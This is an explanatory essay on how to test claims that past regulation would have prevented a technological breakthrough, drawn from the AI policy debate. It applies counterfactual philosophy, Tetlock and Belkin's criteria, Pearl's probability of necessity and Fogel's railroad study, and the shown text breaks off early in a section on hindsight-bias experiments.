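# Would the Rule Have Stopped It? Evaluating Claims That Past Regulation Would Have Prevented a Breakthrough

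## The claim and how it is used in AI policy

A prevention claim is a counterfactual of the form "if this rule had been in force, that breakthrough would not have happened". Opponents of regulation have made prevention claims about the printing press, the aeroplane, the microprocessor and the internet, and in recent years they have used them in the debate over rules for artificial intelligence. Supporters of regulation make a matching claim, that a rule nobody passed would have prevented a harm. Nobody can rerun history to check either kind of claim, but historians, economists and psychologists have methods for checking parts of them.

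Steven Sinofsky, who spent decades leading products at Microsoft, made his version of the claim in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), the week President Biden signed an executive order on AI. He asked readers to imagine that officials had worried, when microprocessors were new, about calculators outdoing the best human mathematicians, and had capped how fast a chip could run or how large a number it could compute. In *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024), John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, asked whether more censorship, or "regulating" the development of printing, would have been good, given that the press spread Luther's pamphlets and also made the scientific journal possible. The blog post *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) reprints the passage.

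Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, favors the light regulation of the 1990s internet. Lawfare notes that his 2024 op-ed with former senator Phil Gramm opens by praising President Clinton's light touch. In September 2025 he released a "light-touch" framework for AI, with a draft bill that would let companies ask for waivers from regulations (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025). He was still urging free markets for AI in June 2026 (Bolt, *Ted Cruz*, 2026).

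People made the argument through the second half of 2026. In July, economists and AI researchers including sixteen Nobel laureates signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a call to prepare for AI's effect on the economy. Cochrane answered them the following week in *AI*, a podcast episode from the libertarian Cato Institute. He said that early aeroplanes were dangerous, and nobody required regulators to tell Orville Wright how to set the flaps. Later that month, in *Steven Sinofsky*, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed what past technological revolutions can teach, and Sinofsky argued that governments are again rushing to regulate something they do not yet understand.

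By mid-September, members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Juan Londoño, a technology policy analyst at Cato, expects more. He describes members of the new Congress as keen on heavy regulation, though a bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch (Londoño 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). That administration has used export controls to keep Anthropic's most capable models off the market for some weeks, which Londoño calls "a licensing system in disguise" (Londoño 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*). For a legislator voting on a licensing law, claims that past regulation would have prevented a breakthrough serve as evidence that the law could prevent a future one. If those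 claims are wrong, the legislator may give up a protection to save a breakthrough that was never at risk.

### From a slogan to a testable claim

The claim has the form "if R, then not X", where R is a rule and X is a breakthrough. People who use it often leave R or X vague. Londoño wrote in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that "more confrontational regulation" of the internet "would have been disastrous". That may be so, but the phrase could cover anything from a privacy statute to a state monopoly, so a reader cannot check what it would have done. X also needs to be specific. "The internet would not exist" and "the largest internet companies would not be American" are different losses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

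Cruz's statements vary in strength as well as subject. At a 2024 hearing he told colleagues that the tech boom happened in America "in part because" Washington took a hands-off approach to the early internet, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*. In May 2025 he called American leadership "the direct result" of those decisions, as quoted in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. By that September he was telling audiences that Europe's demand for prior approval "killed the tech industry" there, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. The 2024 wording is consistent with a smaller American boom under stricter rules, whereas "killed" implies that strict rules prevent a boom entirely.

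For "if R, then not X" to be true, five things have to hold together:

1. Coverage: the rule, as written, applied to the people and the work that produced X.
2. Compliance: those people would have obeyed it.
3. No workaround: the rule left open no other lawful route to the same result.
4. No replacement: nobody else, at home or abroad, would have made X instead.
5. Permanence: the loss would have lasted.

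The steps in the claim are easier to accept one at a time than all together. If there are five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about a third.

Sinofsky's cap on chip speed covers the microprocessor because he invented the rule to do so. He also tried the harder task of showing that the wording of a real rule would have covered a past technology. The 2023 order defined AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. Sinofsky pointed out that a 1981 finance spreadsheet that gave buy and sell advice would qualify. He is right about the definition, but meeting it did not by itself create a duty. The order's reporting duties for developers applied to a much narrower category, models with tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a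 model) that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. No spreadsheet of 1981 came near that category. Sinofsky also warned that the order's broad phrases would become springboards for further regulation. Perhaps they would have, but then the prevention would have come from later rules that nobody had yet written.

Cochrane's own example is awkward for the strong form of the claim because compliance was incomplete. The Catholic Church was a powerful institution and censored print where it could, but pamphlets still circulated and the Reformation happened anyway. Cochrane does not say otherwise. He asks whether more censorship would have been good, and a church with better means of enforcement might have done more damage.

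Workarounds depend on small details of a rule's wording. A cap on the largest number a chip could handle would not have stopped programmers from splitting big numbers into pieces and processing them in several steps, as they routinely did on the early chips. Sinofsky gives a real example, the American restrictions on encryption. By his account, the government could ban compiled software but not research or the publication of code, because those are speech. Opponents made the point by printing encryption code on a T-shirt.

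The two sides of the AI debate divide oddly over replacement. Foxhall and Dey (2026), in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*, reported an exchange at a Texas festival in September between Representative Jodey Arrington, who wants the United States to put winning the race with China first, and Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, who wants regulation. Arrington's worry makes sense only if China would go on to build what American companies did not, but in that case an American rule would change who gets the technology without preventing it. Hyams replied that many Chinese innovations rest on American models, so China would slow down too, like a water skier behind a motor boat. That is a good answer to Arrington, but it also makes it more plausible that an American rule could hold AI back everywhere, as opponents of regulation fear. Cochrane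 said in July that the United States could slow AI at home but not in China, and in the same answer he listed technologies that regulation had shut off for a generation. These statements are consistent if they concern different technologies, but hard to reconcile if they concern the same one.

### Delay, relocation and redirection

When one of the five conditions fails, the rule may still have had an effect. It may have delayed the breakthrough, moved it to another country, or led researchers to reach it by another method or turn to another use of the same science. Most of the stock examples in the AI debate describe one of these effects, even when the speaker talks as though the technology had been lost.

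| Outcome | What happens to the breakthrough | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | It never happens, anywhere | Sinofsky's cap on chip speed, if everyone had obeyed it and nobody had repealed it |
| Delay | It comes later | Europe, in Cochrane's account, went without genetically modified foods for a generation |
| Relocation | It happens somewhere else | China, in Cochrane's account, burned its treasure ships in the 1400s, and Europeans took the lead at sea |
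| Redirection | Effort goes to another method or use | The United States, Sinofsky notes, has many nuclear warheads and few nuclear power plants |

A rule can do harm without preventing a breakthrough. Cochrane blames the long pause in nuclear power for today's climate problem and for costly electricity, and if he is even partly right, the delay did serious harm. If a rule instead moves the work to another country, that matters a great deal to a senator concerned about American jobs but hardly at all to a patient who can buy the drug from abroad.

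Redirection is the easiest of these to overlook, because the people and the money do not disappear. The Health Care Blog gives the example of Geron, a biotechnology company that turned to cancer treatment with its remaining funds after regulatory delay. In 2024, 34 years into its research, it won Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for a drug. A count of approved drugs would include this success but not the work Geron dropped.

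Two other arguments often accompany prevention claims and need separate treatment. The first is about foresight. Part of Cochrane's point about printing is that nobody in Luther's day foresaw what the press would lead to, so nobody could have written a sensible rule for it. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* reads the essay's central conclusion as being that governments should not regulate AI until they have experience of what it does and what it costs. The essay's closing pages, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, add that the regulatory state cannot do anything about unforeseen consequences. This could be a good reason to wait even if no past rule would have prevented anything. But it is hard to reconcile with confident prevention claims, because anyone who thinks the course of a technology is unforeseeable should also be modest about the course it would have taken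 under a different law.

The other argument is about value. *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I* quotes a reply to Sinofsky in which Ian Betteridge granted that rules stifle innovation and said that many of them should. Nobody will get a permit for an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, nor should they. A prevention claim can be true and still fail to show that the rule was a mistake, because the harms the rule would have stopped also count.

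### The mirror claim

Supporters of regulation also argue from history. They claim "if R, then not H", where H is a harm, usually the harm done by social media. According to Londoño, the theme behind calls for heavy regulation of AI is that the United States took a hands-off approach to social media, misinformation and polarization followed, and the country must not repeat the mistake. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) extend the argument to other markets that Big Tech runs, including search, app stores and cloud computing. They wrote on 2 December that the country "never regulated" the problems of these markets and that this "led to" new scales of market concentration and to opacity.

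"Led to" makes the missing rule a cause, so the mirror claim has to pass the same five tests. Suppose the missing rule was a limit on mergers. It would have had to cover the deals that mattered, and the companies would have had to obey it. They would also have needed to lack other lawful ways to dominate, such as copying a smaller rival's product. The tests also require that no other company would have grown just as dominant in their place, and that the effect would have lasted. Some limit on mergers might well pass. "We should have regulated" cannot, because, like "confrontational regulation," it doesn't specify a rule to test.

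The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, responded to the social media version of the claim in 2025. *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that people disagree about what regulation should achieve. Some would have wanted platforms to remove more content and others less, and a ban on targeted advertising might have led to subscription fees. Lawmakers also disagree about how to regulate. Congress still has no federal privacy law because members cannot agree on whether individuals may sue, whether federal law should override state law, and whether users must opt in or opt out. ITIF doubts that lawmakers could have agreed twenty years ago, when they knew less. It also argues that rules can do unintended harm, and its examples include a law against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger.

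The strongest of these three objections is that rules can misfire, since a rule can stop one harm and cause another. Disagreement about ends is a real problem for someone who says that regulation would have produced a better internet, but much less of one for someone who says that a single rule would have prevented a single harm. Doubt that Congress could have agreed on a rule matters when deciding whether lawmakers deserve blame, but not when asking what the rule would have done if it had been in force. That doubt applies equally to Sinofsky, who insists that his imagined limits are "not fantasies" but cites books, films and university debates as his evidence, and no bill.

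ITIF then says that nobody can accurately predict an AI-enabled world twenty years ahead, and in the next sentence calls the potential economic cost of regulating AI too early "massive". The word "potential" softens this a little, but ITIF has just criticized its opponents for claiming to know how an untried policy would turn out.

### Kinds of evidence

Because a prevention claim has several parts, different evidence bears on different parts, and no single method covers them all.

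- Documents are the minutes, letters, guidelines and laboratory records of the time. They can establish what a rule required, whom it bound and what people did while it was in force, which makes them the best source on coverage and compliance. The scientists who first spliced genes between organisms in the 1970s left a good many.
- A comparison between countries sets places with different rules for the same technology side by side, as one can for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). It can show whether work stopped or moved. Its weakness is that countries differ in much besides their rules.
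- A before-and-after count tallies something, such as new drugs per year, on each side of the date when a rule began. Anything else that changed around that date will distort it.
- A natural experiment is a situation in which events, and not researchers, put a rule on some people or places and not on similar others. If the two groups really were alike, a later difference between them probably comes from the rule.
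- Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that came under a rule with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new drugs fall from 40 a year to 28 in a country that adopts a rule and from 40 to 34 in a neighbour that does not. The regulated country lost 12 and the neighbour lost 6, so the method puts the effect of the rule at 6 drugs a year. The estimate is only as good as the assumption that both countries would have changed alike without the rule.
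- A laboratory experiment, for this purpose, gives volunteers a story and asks what would have happened otherwise. It tests the people who make such judgements and not the rule itself. One thing it can detect is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable once it is known.
- A backtest applies the text of a rule to past cases, to see which of them it would have covered and what it would have required. Sinofsky's spreadsheet was an informal one. Anyone can do the same with California's SB 1047, a bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the models that companies have released.

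At the Senate Commerce Committee hearing transcribed in *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz said that the American and European economies were nearly equal in size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger. This favourite statistic of his is, in effect, a difference-in-differences comparison between one country and one bloc. It assumes that Europe fairly represents what America would have become under European rules. But Cruz himself credits the gap to both technology and the shale revolution, and the shale revolution has nothing to do with how Washington treated the internet.

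## What must be true for a rule to have prevented a breakthrough

Cruz's comparison of America with Europe, like any prevention claim, depends on what would have happened in a world that nobody has observed. Philosophers have tried to work out what makes a statement about such a world true, and statisticians and economic historians have tried to estimate what would have happened in one.

### The nearest world in which the rule holds

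The best-known account comes from a 1973 book by the American philosopher David Lewis. Lewis ranked possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. On this view, as Kment puts it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if p had been the case, q would have been the case" is true when q holds in all the closest worlds where p holds. *Counterfactuals* (2025), a handout for a metaphysics course, uses Lewis's example, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". The sentence means that kangaroos topple over in all the worlds where they lack tails but that otherwise resemble ours as closely as the missing tails allow. A remote world in which tailless kangaroos walk on crutches does not make the sentence false.

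On this account, "if R had been in force, X would not have happened" is true only if X does not happen in any of the nearest worlds where R is in force. If X happens in even one of them, we can say at most that R might have prevented it. Many arguments that a rule would have prevented a breakthrough show only that it might have.

Lewis's account needs a measure of how near other possible worlds are to ours, and overall resemblance is the wrong one. A world where the rule was in force and the breakthrough happened anyway resembles ours more than a world where the rule prevented it, so nearly every prevention claim would be false from the start. The philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem in 1975 with the example of President Nixon pressing the nuclear button. The world most like ours would be one where the mechanism failed and no war followed. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking kinds of resemblance.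 The other world should match ours exactly until about the time of the change and break the laws of nature as little as possible, while approximate similarity afterwards counts for little or nothing. Kment offers several counterexamples to that ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers first developed similarity accounts to study the logic of counterfactuals, and that attempts to use them to decide which particular counterfactuals are true have met "intense criticism". Lewis states the question well, but anyone who claims that a rule would have prevented a breakthrough must still work out most of the answer.

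The nearest world in which a rule existed is hard to identify because the rule could have taken many forms. Suppose someone claims that if the United States had licensed home computers from 1977, nobody would have invented the electronic spreadsheet. The licence might have required a one-page form or a year-long safety review. Congress, an agency or a dozen states might have imposed it. Officials might have inspected factories or only fined a few sellers after complaints. If the nearest world is the one that changes as little as possible, it probably has the mildest version of the rule, which is also the least likely to have stopped anyone. Anyone who claims that licensing would have prevented the spreadsheet therefore has to argue for a more distant world.

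It also matters how we imagine the rule came about. The philosopher Veli Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with his breakfast. If there had been no oatmeal because his children had eaten it, he would have had bread, but if there had been none because he had not been to the shop, there would probably have been no bread either. He recommends removing the oatmeal and leaving everything else alone. Applied to the licence, that means putting the law on the books without also imagining the fatal fire or the public panic that led Congress to pass it.

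Political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), thinks such "surgical" changes are unrealistic. He considers the claim that Nixon, had he won the 1960 election, would have ordered an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The same hawkish Nixon might well have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

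Virmajoki's method suits a legislator who wants to know what a law does, and Lebow's suits a historian who wants to know how events would have gone. It is a mistake to mix them by adding only the rule to the past and then also counting the damage from the hostile politics that would have produced it.

### Six criteria and an invented claim

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, a 1996 book they edited, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging historical counterfactuals. The claim about home computers shows how the criteria work. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for a home computer, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979.

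1. Clarity. The claim must specify its cause and its effect. Let the licence be a form and a fifty-dollar fee for each buyer, and let "spreadsheet" mean any program that recalculates a table when the user changes a number. If the effect were only that VisiCalc itself would not have appeared, the claim would be easier to defend and much less interesting.
2. Logical consistency, or cotenability. The principles that link cause to effect must be compatible with each other and with the cause. Someone who says that spreadsheets were enormously useful to business, and also that only hobbyists would ever have written one, is in difficulty. The more useful the program, the stronger the incentive for somebody to write it for office computers.
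3. Historical consistency, or the minimal-rewrite rule. The claim should change as few established facts as possible. Congress had little reason to think about home computers in 1977, so a licensing law needs other changes to explain it. Federal regulators did limit radio interference from home computers a few years later, and a stricter version of that rule would be a smaller rewrite.
4. Theoretical consistency. The linking principles should agree with established theory. Economics supports the step from a fee to fewer buyers. It gives no support to the step from fewer buyers to no spreadsheet, since the managers and accountants who wanted one could afford the fee.
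5. Statistical consistency. The principles should also agree with established frequencies. Fifty dollars on a machine that cost about $1,300 is a rise of 4 per cent. Even if each 1 per cent rise in price cut sales by 3 per cent, which would be a strong response, about 88 per cent of the buyers would remain.
6. Projectability. The principles should have consequences that one can check elsewhere. If licences stop hobbyists from inventing, then amateur radio ought to show it, because American radio amateurs have needed a federal licence since 1912. They kept building equipment, and in 1961 a group of them got a home-made satellite into orbit.

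The claim is weak, and imagining a harsher rule only partly strengthens it. A ban on selling computers to private individuals would have been much more likely to stop the spreadsheet, but it would also require a much larger change to American history.

Scholars disagree about how much the criteria can do. Lebow thinks they can weed out bad counterfactuals but cannot validate good ones. He says the social sciences have few, if any, generally accepted theories, so people can often meet the demand for theoretical consistency by using the theories of their own school. He cites reports that counterfactuals of convenience were common in Soviet studies during the cold war. Tetlock and Belkin themselves found it disturbing that each school of thought could supply its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is untroubled by this and would map the alternative histories that each theory allows. That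 is reasonable for a scholar, but a legislator who has to vote will want to know which of those histories fit the evidence.

Lebow's list adds two requirements that matter for rules. One is to ask what would have had to be true for the rule to exist. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures could have cut deaths from the Black Death. Lebow replies that fourteenth-century towns did not know that human action could affect the spread of disease, and lacked the authority to close trade over merchants' objections. The same question applies to the mirror claim, when someone says a government should have adopted a rule against a harm nobody yet understood. But the question, like ITIF's doubt that Congress could have agreed on a rule, bears more on blame than on what the rule would have done.

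Lebow's other requirement is to ask what would have happened next, since later events can undo a change. He cites two historians who think that Spain could have landed an army in England in 1588 and would almost certainly have conquered it, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon, under a weaker king. Officials could likewise undo the effect of a rule by repealing the rule after three years.

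### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced the search for the nearest world with something closer to an experiment on a model. One describes how the outcome depends on its causes, changes the one cause in question, leaves the other mechanisms as they are, and sees what follows. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, use this to define the probability of necessity (PN): the chance that an event would not have occurred without its cause, given that both did occur. For a prevention claim the cause is the absence of the rule and the event is the breakthrough, so

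PN = the chance of no breakthrough had the rule been in force, given that there was no rule and the breakthrough happened.

The calculation is conditional on the breakthrough having happened, so it starts by using that fact to update beliefs about the background conditions. Because the breakthrough happened, the science was probably ready, the money available and the right people at work, and those conditions might have produced it under the rule as well.

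Nobody can observe the same field with and without the rule, but people can sometimes compare groups. Call the chance of the breakthrough p0 without the rule and p1 with it, and assume that nothing else drives both the rule and the outcome. Tian and Pearl prove that PN then lies between two limits:

(p0 − p1) / p0 ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p1) / p0

If p1 is larger than p0, the lower limit is 0. Counts show why these limits hold. Suppose that of 100 similar fields of research, 50 would produce a breakthrough without the rule and 30 with it. If the rule never helps, the 30 are all among the 50, so the rule prevents 20 of the 50 breakthroughs and PN is 0.4. But a rule may help some fields, for instance by reassuring investors or the public. In the extreme case, the 30 fields that succeed under the rule would all have failed without it. The rule then prevents all 50 of the original breakthroughs,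 and PN is 1. The averages are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which one is true.

| p0 | p1 | PN is at least | PN is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, only 20 fields in 100 fail under the rule, so it can have prevented at most 20 of the 90 successes, which sets the upper limit on PN. In the last row, the rule has no average effect, but PN could still be anything, because the rule might have prevented success in some fields and caused it in an equal number of others.

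The lower limit exceeds one half only when p0 is more than twice p1. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling of risk to test whether an exposure "more probably than not" caused a plaintiff's illness. The plaintiff's argument is similar to the mirror claim, since it holds that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's action. The test is conservative because PN can exceed one half even when the risk has not doubled.

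The assumption that nothing else affects both the rule and the outcome is strong. Suppose the countries without the rule also had better universities. They made breakthroughs in 50 of their 100 fields, and would have made 42 under the rule. The countries with the rule still made 30, so a naive comparison gives a PN of 0.4. The true loss is 8 breakthroughs out of 50, so PN is 0.16 if the rule never helps. Tian and Pearl give a correction for this, but it requires knowing how the unregulated countries would have fared under the rule, usually from an experiment or a careful adjustment for the differences between countries. Without that assumption or this knowledge, data on where the rule applied and where breakthroughs happened put no limit on PN.

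It is also hard to decide which fields count as similar. Freedman and Stark, two critics whom Tian and Pearl discuss, suggest judging a plaintiff only by people who share that plaintiff's characteristics. Tian and Pearl answer that matching on every detail would leave a group of one, and PN would be either 0 or 1. They prefer to use the most specific characteristics for which reliable data exist. For the spreadsheet, that might mean business software of the 1970s. Choosing "all inventions" or "programs written by business students" would give different numbers.

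Cruz's remark that prior approval "killed the tech industry" in Europe concerns a different probability, the chance that Europe, which has the rules and lacks the industry, would have had the industry without them. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency. In the example of 100 fields, 70 produce nothing under the rule. If the rule never helps, 20 of those 70 would have succeeded without it, a probability of 0.29. Showing that a rule would have stopped an American success is therefore not enough to show that the same rule explains why Europe lacks one.

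### Multiplying the links

For most famous breakthroughs there are no groups to compare, and the alternative is to estimate the chance of each of the five conditions in turn, assuming the earlier ones hold. Suppose the chance is 0.8 that the rule covered the work, 0.9 that the researchers would have obeyed it, 0.5 that they had no lawful workaround, and 0.3 that nobody else would have made the breakthrough in their place. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 0.11 that the world would have gone without the breakthrough, at least for a time. If the chance that the loss would have lasted is 0.5, the chance of permanent prevention is about 0.05, even though none of the five estimates is below 0.3.

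Lebow illustrates the same arithmetic with his own claim that if Mozart had lived to sixty-five, he would have founded a new style that would have held romanticism in check, nationalism would have been weaker, and there would have been no world wars and no Holocaust. If each step has an even chance, a chain of five steps has about a 3 per cent chance of holding, and a chain of eight has less than half of one per cent.

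Multiplying can give too high or too low a result, though. The most common mistake is to use unconditional chances. When a rule leaves no workaround, many countries have often adopted it in the same form, which makes replacement from abroad less likely too. If the chance of no replacement is 0.3 in general but 0.8 where there is no workaround, the correct calculation uses 0.8, and the product is about 0.29.

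The chain also describes only one way a rule could have prevented the result. A rule that did not cover the work might still have scared off its funders. If there was a 0.2 chance that the rule did not apply, and a 0.1 chance that nervous funders would then have stopped the work for good, the probability of prevention rises by 0.02. Lebow warns that any one detailed alternative history is very improbable simply because it is detailed, and that this does not show that the actual history had to happen. A prevention claim requires only that X be missing, which could happen in many ways. A critic can also make any claim look hopeless by dividing it into more steps and giving each one a chance of a half. The five conditions are worth keeping separate because different evidence bears on each, but there is no reason to divide them further without new evidence for the new pieces.

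### What a delay costs

When the fifth condition fails, the rule only delays the breakthrough, and the loss is the benefit from the years of delay. Suppose an invention is worth $10 billion a year indefinitely. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, because money now is worth more than money later, those benefits are worth $200 billion today. A four-year delay loses the first four years of benefit, worth about $35 billion after discounting, or 18 per cent of the total. Attributing the full $200 billion to the rule would overstate its cost more than fivefold.

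Weighting these losses by the probabilities from the chain makes the figure smaller still. With a 5 per cent chance of losing $200 billion permanently and another 5 per cent chance of losing $35 billion through delay, the expected loss is roughly $12 billion. This is a low estimate, because it ignores cases where a workaround or replacement takes some years to arrive.

The loss from a delay also depends on whether the invention, once released, is as useful as it would have been without the delay. Suppose the benefit starts at $1 billion in the first year, rises by $1 billion a year to $10 billion, and stays there. If the invention is released four years late but immediately provides the yearly benefit it would have reached by then, the loss before discounting is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, or $10 billion. If the benefit instead starts at $1 billion and grows at the original rate, the loss is $40 billion.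 A delay can also do harm that later benefits cannot undo. If a medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, a four-year delay results in 40,000 deaths that it would have prevented.

### Fogel's railroads

The economic historian Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is the model for a counterfactual worked out in figures. It estimated what the American economy of 1890 would have lost without railroads. Most historians then regarded railroads as indispensable to American growth, and Fogel began by expecting to confirm this, according to a review essay by the economic historian Lance Davis. The size of the loss is the part of a prevention claim that people most often leave unestimated, though Fogel did not address whether a rule could have stopped the railroads.

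Fogel argued that the fact that everybody used railroads proved little. If railroads had been only slightly cheaper than canals, and just as good in other ways, shippers would all have switched, but the country would have gained little. Leunig (2010) explains in *Social savings* that Fogel therefore compared the actual cost of shipping a year's goods with what it would have cost to ship them between the same places without railroads. He called the difference the social saving.

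For trade between regions, he estimated the cost of moving wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South by rail and by water, adding losses from water transport such as spoiled cargoes and frozen canals. The saving from rail came to 0.6 per cent of gross national product (GNP). For shorter hauls within regions, where wagons were the costly alternative, he allowed for farmers adapting to the lack of railroads. Working from detailed maps, as a canal engineer would, he designed 37 extra canals totalling 5,000 miles. He also allowed for better roads and for some land going out of use. His upper estimate, extended roughly to all freight but excluding passengers, was 4.7 per cent of the GNP of 1890.

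Davis restates the result as a delay, saying that without railroads Americans would have reached their income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. A three-month delay fits the smaller estimates better than the total. In an economy growing by 4 per cent a year, three months of growth is 1 per cent of income, and making up 4.7 per cent takes more than a year.

The best-known logical criticism comes from the philosopher Jon Elster. Fogel had suggested that without railroads there would have been a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster objected that a country with the technology to build cars would almost certainly have built railroads too, so the principle behind Fogel's suggestion undercuts the assumption that there were no railroads. Tetlock and Belkin use this as their example of a failure of cotenability. Virmajoki thinks Elster misunderstands the purpose of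 a counterfactual, since one should remove the railroads and leave the laws of invention unchanged. The criticism affects only a side argument, because the 4.7 per cent depends on canals, wagons and roads, and includes no early cars.

The chief objection to the social saving figure is that it counts what shippers would have paid but ignores what cheap transport did for the rest of the economy. Paul David argued in 1969 that these knock-on gains might be ten times as large, though Leunig notes that he gave no examples of industries where this happened. Leunig gives the example of Sears, whose 786-page catalogue for 1897 depended on sending large numbers of parcels quickly and reliably.

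Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, quantified the objection using county records from the Census of Manufactures. They found that manufacturers were using too few workers and materials, for reasons such as limited credit, so any expansion brought in more revenue than it cost. Railroads encouraged expansion across the country. They estimated that without railroads, national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 per cent lower, on top of the 2.7 per cent loss Fogel found for farm goods, making the total about three times his figure. Fogel's imagined canals would have recovered only a small share of this loss.

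Even this depends on what a world without railroads is assumed to look like. The 5.5 per cent loss is for a United States with the same population. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also consider a world in which fewer immigrants came, so that those who did were as well off as they actually were, and there the loss is 27 per cent. The data and model are the same, so the fivefold difference comes from the choice of what to hold fixed. Fogel's method holds up better than his conclusion, because he wrote down his assumptions and later economists could change them one at a time to see how the answer changed.

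### The successes that claims mention, and the rest

Fogel picked one technology and looked for evidence against its importance. People who make prevention claims usually look only at a success. The invented numbers below, for 100 projects that a rule might have affected, illustrate the problem.

| | Turned out valuable | Failed or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would have stopped it | 2 | 18 |
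| The rule would have let it through | 8 | 72 |

Someone who says that the rule would have prevented a breakthrough is pointing to one of the 2 projects in the top left cell. The claim may be true, but it leaves out the 18 below-par projects that the rule would also have stopped and the 8 good ones that it would have let through. The rule stops a fifth of the good projects and a fifth of the below-par ones, so it doesn't distinguish between them. If it stopped the same 2 good projects but 60 below-par ones instead of 18, it would distinguish between them quite well.

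Judging the rule requires weighing the outcomes as well as counting them in the cells. If most of the 18 were harmless flops, stopping them saved only the money that investors would have wasted, and one great invention could easily outweigh that. If three of the 18 would have poisoned people, the harm prevented could outweigh the invention. Supporters of regulation make the same error with the right-hand column when they name a disaster that a rule would have stopped but not the useful work it would also have stopped.

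When a strict rule was in force, nobody can name the breakthroughs it prevented. Known successes without regulation will therefore outnumber known successes lost to it, whatever the true numbers are. This imbalance helps opponents of a rule who cite past successes, and it also helps defenders of an existing rule who ask for examples of what it prevented. Hindsight bias makes the problem worse, because a well-known success looks as though it was always the likely result of leaving people unregulated.

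### Alternatives that nobody can imagine

Every method so far requires somebody to imagine how things would have gone otherwise, using only the knowledge they have. Virmajoki's later paper, *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (2022), discusses an argument by the philosopher Luca Tambolo about histories of science. To be plausible, an imagined history must obey what we know about how the world works, and we know that from the science we actually have. So historians' alternative histories of science tend to end up close to the real one. Virmajoki calls these "leaking counterfactuals". They make our own science look inevitable, but they would do so whether or not it was, because they are built from present knowledge.

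The historian Niall Ferguson proposes counting only the alternatives that people at the time considered. Virmajoki answers that some physicists at the end of the nineteenth century wrongly thought fundamental change in their subject was impossible. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from many such cases that scientists regularly fail to conceive of serious rivals to their theories that later turn out to fit the earlier evidence equally well. Critics reply that modern science is more stable and better tested than the science Stanford draws on, so the past may be a poor guide to how much scientists still fail to conceive of.

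If a rule had stopped one scientist from making a discovery, someone else's making it looks more certain when the discovery is about nature. Virmajoki's example is the physicist Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron. Had he not done so, someone else would have measured it using identical electrons. Virmajoki contrasts this with Hitler, without whom there might have been no war in 1939, and no second occasion quite like it. A gene or a chemical reaction is like the electron because other scientists can still discover it, and the rate at which scientists independently make the same discovery is evidence of how soon they would. A particular company or network design may be closer to the one-off case, which would make a replacement less certain.

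For technologies, the same limit can make a loss look too large. When we take away a familiar invention, we can picture the gap but not what people would have built to fill it. Fogel could draw his canals because engineers had long built canals and he could look up what they cost. No one can estimate the cost of the form of transport that engineers might have developed between 1830 and 1890 if there had been no railroads to work on.

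## Experiments on how people judge what might have been

People who estimate the chance of a breakthrough under a different rule usually already know that the breakthrough happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how that knowledge distorts judgement and how the wording of a question can change the answer. Their experiments measure errors across groups of people. They cannot show that a particular prevention claim is false, because someone can reason badly and still reach a true conclusion.

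### Knowing how things turned out

Research on hindsight bias began with Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating which outcome had happened, but the sentence was true for only one of these groups. All the students were told to base their estimates on the information in the passage.

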